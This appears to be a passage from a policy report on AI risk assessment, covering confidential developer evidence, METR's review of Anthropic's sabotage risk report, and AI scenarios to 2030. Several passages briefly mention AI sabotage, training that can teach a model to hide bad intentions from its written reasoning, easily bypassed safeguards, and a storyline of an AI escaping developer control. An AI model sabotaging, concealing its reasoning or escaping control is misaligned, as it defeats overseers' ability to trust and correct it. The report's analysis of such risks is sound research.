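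A missing asterisk is less informative, because a paper with exactly half its authors at AI companies doesn't get one, and the definition doesn't cover research that companies fund but don't write. The marking is also inconsistent. The technical report on V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has an asterisk, but the *Nature* paper on DeepSeek's R1 model does not.

The asterisk also doesn't show whether anyone can check the result. A company paper with public code and data gets the same mark as a company's summary of a test that no outsider has seen. A second symbol for results whose data are unavailable would fix this.

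### How other assessors handle unpublished sources

The IPCC allows unpublished sources, but not ones kept secret from reviewers. Under an older version of its rules, authors could use unpublished material if they fully justified including it and if experts and reviewers had access to it (IPCC procedures). The IPCC still gives reviewers copies of cited material that is not widely available if they ask during the review period (IPCC 2024). It told reviewers of its report on climate change and land that they would receive unpublished literature strictly for the review (IPCC).

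The IPCC's rule that reviewers can see its sources works for a thesis or an engineering report that is hard to find, but it would not work for most trade secrets, because anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, including a competitor's employees. An AI assessment with the same rule would have to leave out most of what developers know.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, and some of its experts work in the industries concerned. To judge whether a factory can switch to a substitute, the experts may need to know about costs and processes that companies treat as confidential. Only members and people they designate can see the panel's working materials and drafts. But governments have asked the panel for its operating procedures, under terms of reference published by the UN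 Environment Programme, so they can check how it works even when they can't check every figure.

Intelligence agencies go further and may publish a judgement without any of its sources, sometimes with a confidence level. The NCSC does this using probability terms. The 2002 US estimate on Iraq shows the danger of withholding the sources. It expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, and its claims about mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be lying. Readers of the public version could not have known how few sources there were. The Senate Intelligence Committee later read the underlying reports and concluded in 2004 that most of the main judgements were overstated or unsupported. An independent reviewer could have checked the sources before publication while keeping them secret.

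Medicines regulators have the strongest position, because a company can't sell a new drug until they have seen its trial data. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the US regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The regulator had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), but 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive in the journals (94%). Most of the unfavourable trials were never published, and 11 others appeared as successes. A scientist who carefully reviewed every published paper would still have been badly misled, and AI assessors are in the same position because they can't demand the missing results.

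### Pooled and anonymous test results

Government testers can sometimes publish results without exposing any one company. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reported tests of five leading models, identified only by colour. It found that every model whose safeguards it tested was highly vulnerable to simple attempts to bypass them. A government could act on that finding without knowing these models' names, because it applied to all of them.

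Anonymity is more of a problem when the models differ. Suppose four models refuse 99% of dangerous requests and a fifth refuses 54%. The average is 90%, which describes none of them and hides the weakest model, the one that matters most. Testers who can't name the models should at least publish the worst result with the average. They also need enough participants, because if only two companies take part, each can work out the other's result from the average and its own.

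### Anthropic's report and METR's review

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of a document that it may later have to write for more dangerous models. The report assesses the risk that the company's model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and describes this risk as "very low, but not completely negligible".

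The phrase has no defined range, so one reader could take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorses the conclusion but calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the main text. Like the members of Kent's Board, the company and its reviewer agreed on a description without establishing that they meant the same probability.

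The review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft, the planned redactions with their replacement text, and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic staff. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, for example that testers had seen the model's full reasoning and not a summary. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one. METR published the list but was not allowed to publish the answers.

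To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check, but METR's follow-up questions did turn up an error. Anthropic had first said that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

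Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions by four criteria.

| Criterion | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| Scope | The redactions were small, and the public version marked each one where it occurred |
| Justification | The removed text did fall under the stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial information |
| Balance | Publishing the text would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm |
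| Materiality | Only two kinds of removed information affected METR's assessment |

The last criterion is the most useful to an outside assessor. The two kinds of redacted information were an estimate of how much effective compute had grown between models and details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. On METR's advice, the public version says that Anthropic shared this information, so readers at least know what is missing. But METR states that it could not directly verify the compute estimates, so part of the evidence that mattered to the conclusion was hidden from the public and unchecked by the reviewer.

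METR graded the argument on a defined scale. It graded the main conclusion "non-critical" for both its reasoning and its information, which means that each had at least one significant problem that does not significantly affect the key conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. An assessment team could use these grades to decide how much confidence to place in the company's argument, but not to find the probability.

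A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR says the company changed nothing, and that both sides understood the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve the conclusions. A written rule that the company may remove secrets but not conclusions would be much safer than this informal understanding if a reviewer found a serious danger. It would also help if someone other than the developer chose the reviewer, since a company under pressure could pick a lenient one.

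### What later reviews found

METR has since reviewed Anthropic's reports on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed with the sabotage report that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The wording for Opus 4 was nearly the same, so readers can't tell whether the risk stayed the same or rose tenfold. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its conclusion about a partly redacted report therefore relied in part on public evidence.

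The second report argued that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found in May that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, but METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which would have been hard to discover from the published summary.

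METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had needed to rely on the company's original evidence. An assessment that reported only "an outside reviewer agreed" would omit this, the most important part of the review. In its updated version, METR (2026) tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed a conclusion, and other assessments could easily do the same.

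### What the law requires developers to disclose

These reviews were voluntary. Bengio and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require developers to share information about risks in some cases.

California requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require an outsider to read that text and say whether the redactions matter. Developers must also send a state agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027 the agency must publish a yearly report of combined, anonymised information about serious safety incidents, which could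 give assessors their first official count.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents and give the European Commission technical documentation on request. The Commission can also test models itself, but must protect the companies' trade secrets. Neither law gives the UN AI Panel or Bengio's team a right to see what regulators receive.

Assessors could still benefit from confidential evidence if regulators agreed to read draft findings and say whether they knew of anything that contradicted them. A regulator could answer "yes" without naming a company or revealing a test result, and the assessors could then lower their confidence in the finding or leave it ungraded.

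More disclosure does not necessarily make results comparable. Jackson and colleagues point out that both laws leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined, so two companies can both comply and still produce documents that have little in common. They recommend independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure". For example, the public could see a summary, accredited reviewers could see a fuller report, and regulators could see everything.

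### How much should secret evidence count?

A developer that shares only some of its results can mislead assessors without saying anything false. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. Ten independent tests are available. A harmless model passes each one 90% of the time, and a dangerous model passes each one 50% of the time. If the assessor chooses three tests in advance and the model passes them all, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 15%.

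If the developer instead runs all ten tests and shares three passes of its own choice, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 49%. This is because even a dangerous model will pass at least three of the ten tests about 95% of the time. The assessor would receive the same three results in both cases, but their strength as evidence depends on how the developer chose them.

Companies could solve much of this problem without revealing secrets. They could register their tests before running them, as drug companies do with clinical trials, or at least publish a complete list of the tests they ran, including those whose results they withhold. Assessors would then know which results they hadn't seen and could ask about them.

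If a company won't provide such a list, assessors can ask whether the company would have shown them the result if it had come out the other way. Companies have an obvious motive to share reassuring results, so these deserve less weight than unwelcome ones. But bad news can also serve a company's interests, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence of how capable the model is.

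IPCC authors base confidence on evidence and agreement, which are harder to judge when the evidence is secret, and a private review by a committee doesn't make a result more reliable. Authors could therefore give two confidence levels when confidential evidence changes their assessment. For example, they could write "medium confidence from published studies; high confidence if we include an unpublished trial that two of us read in full". Governments can then choose which level to use based on whether they trust the authors.

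Two confidence levels would make a report longer and harder to read, so authors should use them only for findings where the difference could change a decision. If the developer lets no outsider examine the evidence, the authors should attribute the result to the developer and give it no confidence level of their own.

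## How is assessment kept apart from scenario analysis?

Many AI risks depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, such as whether governments will agree to limit the training of AI models in 2028. Even an assessor with access to every developer's private files couldn't find out what those decisions will be. Climate scientists have the same difficulty, since warming by 2100 depends partly on physics, which they can study, and partly on how much coal, oil and gas people will burn. They therefore use scenarios to describe possible emissions, without saying how probable each one is, and state in the assessment report how much warming is likely under each.

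### Warming under five emissions scenarios

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science used five main scenarios. The ranges are for average warming in 2081–2100 compared with 1850–1900.

| Emissions | Best estimate | Very likely range | Probability of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C | None given |
| Low | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C | None given |
| Intermediate | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C | None given |
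| High | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C | None given |
| Very high | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C | None given |

Each row is a forecast that assumes a particular scenario. The authors could say "very likely" because they know a good deal about how the climate responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas. They stated that they did not assess how likely the scenarios themselves were. Governments can still learn from the table that the choice between the very low and very high paths matters more than any remaining doubt about the physics, because the top of the very low range is well below the bottom of the very high one.

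### The dispute of 2001

The IPCC published an earlier set of 40 emissions scenarios in 2000. The team that wrote them, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, included no climate policy in any scenario and declined to call any of them the most likely. The IPCC's 2001 report then projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. That range combined uncertainty about the physics with the differences between scenarios, and the report assigned it no probability.

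Stephen Schneider, the Stanford climatologist who had helped write the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001). He argued that the world had to assess how likely serious warming was before it could decide what to do about it. If the experts gave no odds, he argued, users, most of whom knew less, would invent their own.

Those invented odds could differ widely. A reader who spreads the probability evenly between 1.4 and 5.8°C gets a 30% chance of more than 4.5°C. A reader who thinks the middle of the range is most probable, with the odds falling steadily to zero at both ends, gets 17%. The range doesn't show which reader is right. Some scientists also invented odds, including a team of climate modellers who in July 2001 treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely because they wanted an overall probability distribution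 for warming.

Nakicenovic and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied in *Nature* that year. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. Population, technology and income also depend on each other, so analysts can't draw a random value for each and combine them. Any odds for a scenario would therefore be expert opinion that looked like a measurement, and readers would lose sight of how little anyone knew.

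Their first argument is too broad, at least for short periods. The Canadian intelligence analysts were well calibrated on foreign governments' decisions, even though nobody could rerun those either. But the analysts looked only months ahead, while the emissions scenarios covered a hundred years, and AI scenarios for 2030 fall somewhere in between.

Whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to scenarios also depends on the reader. A large country deciding on its climate policy can't sensibly treat its own emissions as a matter of chance. A coastal town planning a sea wall can treat the world's emissions that way, because it can't noticeably change them and has to build for some sea level. Most governments are in the town's position with frontier AI. They can't decide how fast American and Chinese companies develop it, so Schneider's demand for probabilities is reasonable for them.

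Schneider's later work also shows how much scientists can do without weighting the scenarios. On his website, he compared warming in a scenario that relied heavily on fossil fuels with warming in one that had rapid technological innovation. In the fossil-fuel scenario, the median result passed 3.5°C before 2100, so there was at least a 50% chance of passing it on that path. In the innovation scenario, warming was levelling off by 2100. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, likewise studied how the choice of pathway affects the probability of dangerous warming.

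### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

For its 2013 report, the IPCC used four new pathways called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the extra energy that human activity would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. The designers wanted an even number of pathways so that readers would not treat the middle one as the best guess, but many readers treated the highest one that way.

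RCP8.5 was close to the 90th percentile of published scenarios for a world without climate policy. Researchers had good reason to use it, because the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural variation. But many of them, and many journalists, called it "business as usual". A finding like "under RCP8.5, this city will flood every year" then sounded like a prediction of what would happen if nothing changed.

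In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this label because RCP8.5 assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which had become very hard to believe as clean energy got cheaper. Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four pathways differed little in those first 15 years.

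The IPCC's 2021 report kept a similar scenario but noted that recent developments in the energy sector had made such high emissions improbable. This moved the IPCC some way towards Schneider's position, though it gave no scenario a numerical probability. One reason it kept the scenario was that warming soils and forests might release more carbon than expected, which could lead to high concentrations in the air even with lower emissions. Researchers planning the next round of model runs have since chosen a lower top scenario. Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" misled readers about how likely it was, even though the studies that used it were not wrong about what would happen under it.

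### Storylines

The 2021 report also used "storylines" for outcomes outside the likely range. A storyline describes a physically possible chain of events without giving it a probability. In one, the sea could rise by nearly 2 m by 2100 and up to 5 m by 2150 under very high emissions if ice shelves around Antarctica break up early, the exposed ice cliffs collapse, and Greenland melts faster than the models predict. An engineer designing a coastal power station can use this storyline to check whether workers could raise the defences later, even if nobody knows the odds.

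The IPCC calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", but its definition includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known". An official could easily conclude from the name that experts had judged an outcome improbable when they had made no such judgement. This would be a serious mistake with loss of control of an AI system, because assessors currently have no basis for giving it a likelihood. A better label would be "high-impact storyline, likelihood unknown".

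### The OECD's four trajectories to 2030

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of AI scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine technical experts and used standard foresight methods, such as mapping what drives progress. An OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts. Hobbs and colleagues considered information up to October 2025 and gave no probabilities because they thought the future of AI was too uncertain.

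To make the scenarios concrete, they also extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. For software tasks, they started from GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
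| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

A day in this table is 24 hours, so "24 days" means 576 hours of human work, or more than 14 working weeks. Readers who assume ordinary working days will greatly underestimate it.

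Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show what happens if it changes. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, AI would reach the fourth scenario in 2027. At 3% it would take until 2034, and with no acceleration until 2037. Because a small change in one assumption can move a date by years, the four curves on their graph are illustrations.

Hobbs and colleagues set out reasons for and against each scenario, which is good practice, and describe eight variants, such as an AI that is highly capable but forgetful. A reader could reasonably infer from their text that the two middle scenarios, "progress slows" and "progress continues", are more probable than the outer ones. The experts they asked gave expectations for 2030 that matched these two scenarios, although every expert considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also argue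 against a stall by writing that some useful new algorithms are "likely" by 2030.

Bengio and colleagues included shortened versions of the four scenarios in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and called them "all plausible". The scenarios appear in a separate box that names the OECD as the source, which helps to distinguish them from the findings. But the box omits the experts' expectations and the statement that the scenarios have no probabilities. The two documents are also not independent, because Bengio was one of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, and six of the others were senior advisers on his report.

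### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its *AI Scenarios 2030* because it wants officials to use the scenarios to find out which policies would fail. The scenarios also assume no new action by the UK government, because a scenario in which ministers had already solved the problem would be useless for testing their plans.

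The method dates from the first version in 2023, which drew on more than 70 experts:

1. The team chose five factors that were both very important and very uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate.
2. For each factor, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. This gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. It compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that didn't make sense together, which left 13.
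4. The experts voted for the five most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each.

For the 2026 version, the team made the effect on jobs a separate sixth factor. Six factors with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the new scenarios rate each factor from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625.

| Scenario | AI progress | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Few people adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms |
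| Open Frontier | Slows | Many people adopt AI, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Humans stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI displaces many workers, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks |

Several of the report's key findings are about likelihood, despite its stated scope. The Government Office for Science writes that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" and that the concentration of the frontier AI market is "likely to continue or increase". These judgements, even if sound, belong in an assessment that defines its probability scale and gives the evidence for them.

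It also states that several forces drive rapid adoption "in most futures". Here "most" refers to a handful of scenarios that the team chose partly because they differ from each other, so it isn't a statement about probability, although it sounds like one. If the experts had voted for two more scenarios with slow adoption, "most" might have become "some" without any new evidence.

None of the five scenarios includes a complete halt in progress, and the first key finding is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". Four months earlier, Hobbs and colleagues had found the evidence insufficient to discount a halt. An official who read both documents would have to decide which to believe without a probability from either.

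### Has "progress stalls" survived 2026?

In the OECD's first scenario, AI stops improving soon after 2025, and the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The predicted limit on software tasks is about four and a half hours, twice GPT-5's result.

An AI model passed this limit before the scenario was published. In December 2025 METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That measurement alone was weak evidence, because it was noisy and the model's 80% figure, 27 minutes, was close to GPT-5's. The February 2026 result for Claude Opus 4.6 was much stronger evidence, because even the lower end of the interval Lee gives, five hours, was above the limit.

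Faisal reports a task length of one working week for November's best models, which is already close to the 48 hours in the "progress slows" scenario for 2030. If the length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach the "progress continues" figure for mid-2030 around the beginning of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the older rate, it will reach that figure in early 2029.

Evidence from inside one company also points to faster progress. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting information that same October. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI itself, but Anthropic's redactions limited how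 precisely it could explain its estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Some parts of the "stalls" description still fit, such as AI systems needing people to give them context and check their work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam adds that on OpenAI's internal work, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart suggests. But people also review AI's important decisions in "progress slows", so these results don't favour a stall over a slowdown.

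The scenario as written is therefore no longer plausible, about a year after its evidence cut-off. AI could still stop improving now, but at a much higher level than the scenario assumes. Hobbs and colleagues mention a path on which AI advances quickly until 2027 and then levels off. A government that wants to plan for a plateau should use that version, starting from week-long tasks instead of four-hour ones.

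### What can scenarios without odds say about total risk?

The total probability of a harm is an average of its probabilities in the different scenarios, weighted by how probable each scenario is:

P(harm) = Σ P(harm | *s*) × P(*s*)

Here P(harm | *s*) is the probability of harm if scenario *s* happens, and P(*s*) is the probability that *s* happens. The formula works only if the scenarios are exhaustive and mutually exclusive, meaning that exactly one of them must happen.

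Suppose four such scenarios give a harm probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The total depends on the weights.

| Weights of the four scenarios | Total probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.1% |
| 40%, 40%, 15%, 5% | 2.2% |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 6.5% |
| 5%, 15%, 40%, 40% | 10.2% |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 20% |

Without weights on the scenarios, a government knows only that the total lies between 0.1% and 20%. More research on what would happen within each scenario can't narrow this range much, because most of it comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.

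But assessors can narrow the range without exact weights. If they can say only that the fourth scenario has at most a 10% chance, the total can be no higher than 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. If evidence also rules out the first scenario, as it has ruled out the OECD's stall, the total can be no lower than 1%. Together, these limits reduce a 200-fold range to less than sevenfold. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is much weaker against such limits, because nobody has to pretend to know a precise probability.

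Some decisions can be made without weighting the scenarios. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a harm of £1 billion. If it costs £500,000, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the harm is above 0.05%, which is true in all four scenarios. If it costs £10 million, the threshold rises to 1%, and the government has to form some view of which scenario it is in. Stress tests are best at finding measures that are worth buying in every scenario.

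The formula does not apply to the UK scenarios, because they aren't mutually exclusive. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each, and says it could move from one to another. A future that begins as Slow Burn and becomes Take-Off in 2029 would count towards both, so the weights could add up to more than 100% and the sum would count some harm twice. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the OECD's four trajectories either, since Hobbs and colleagues say these don't cover every plausible future.

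Assessors who want to assign probabilities should therefore replace the scenarios with ranges of a measurable quantity. They could ask experts how long a person would need for the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time in mid-2030: less than a week, between a week and three months, or longer. Exactly one of these ranges must be correct, so experts can give probabilities that add up to 100%.

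Assessors should not be asked for the probability of a whole scenario, because extra details can make it more convincing but never more probable. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They asked another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break with an invasion can't be more probable than a break of any kind.

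### Conditional forecasts as a bridge

Conditional forecasts let assessors connect scenarios to risks without saying which scenario will happen. Assessors can state the probability of a harm if AI reaches a certain level of capability, and readers can make their own estimate of how likely AI is to reach it. In METR's pilot study, for example, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects. An assessment could publish the conditional probability as a shared finding and leave open how likely the condition is.

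The condition has to be clear enough to check. "If an AI system completes half of a named set of month-long tasks by the end of 2028" is much easier to check than "if progress continues," which one person may take to refer to test scores and another to useful work. Forecasters can then score the prediction if the condition is met and discard it if not. If they make forecasts for four different futures, they can score at most one, so they also need conditions that will be settled within a year or two to build up a record.

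A conditional forecast can also mislead a government about the effects of its own choices. Suppose experts say that a major AI-enabled attack has a 30% chance if a country introduces emergency controls and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The controls might still work very well. Governments mostly introduce emergency measures when they already see signs of danger, so the higher forecast may reflect the danger that prompts the controls. To estimate the controls' effect, assessors have to ask how probable an attack is if the country introduces them next month, regardless of what signs it has seen by then.

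### Labels that keep the two apart

When scenarios come without probabilities, readers often treat them as equally likely, as the climate modellers did in 2001. The probability each scenario gets then depends on how the writers happened to divide up the future. If the five UK scenarios are weighted equally, Take-Off gets 20%. But the Government Office for Science also groups them into three rates of progress, and weighting those equally gives Take-Off 33%.

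Other readers treat one scenario as the forecast, and a scenario's name can encourage this. "Progress continues" sounds like what will happen unless something interferes, as "business as usual" did for RCP8.5. A name that describes the assumption, such as "task length doubles every seven months", is duller but harder to mistake for a prediction.

A label saying that a scenario is not a prediction has to appear next to the scenario and on any graph that someone might copy. A statement near the front of the report will not be enough, since most people in the tests of probability words ignored definitions they had to look up. The table shows how a report could word and label the different kinds of statement. The probabilities in it are invented.

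| Kind of statement | Example | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | In this scenario, AI completes three-month software projects by 2030. | No probability assigned; evidence cut-off; what would rule it out |
| Conditional forecast | If AI completes such projects by 2030, this harm is unlikely (10–33%). | Whose judgement it is; confidence level |
| Forecast | AI is likely (66–90%) to complete such projects by 2030. | Whose judgement it is; confidence level; date for checking it |
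| Storyline | An AI system could escape its developer's control in these steps. | Likelihood unknown, or a range if there is evidence for one |

Writers also need to keep "likely" and "will" out of the scenarios, except in sentences that clearly start from the scenario's assumptions. If they reach a judgement about the real future while writing a scenario, as the Government Office for Science did about market concentration, they should move it to the findings and grade it there.

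The note on what would rule a scenario out matters most for AI. Hobbs and colleagues could have written next to "progress stalls" that they would withdraw the scenario if a new model's whole confidence interval was above the four-and-a-half-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.6 met that condition the same month the OECD published the scenario.
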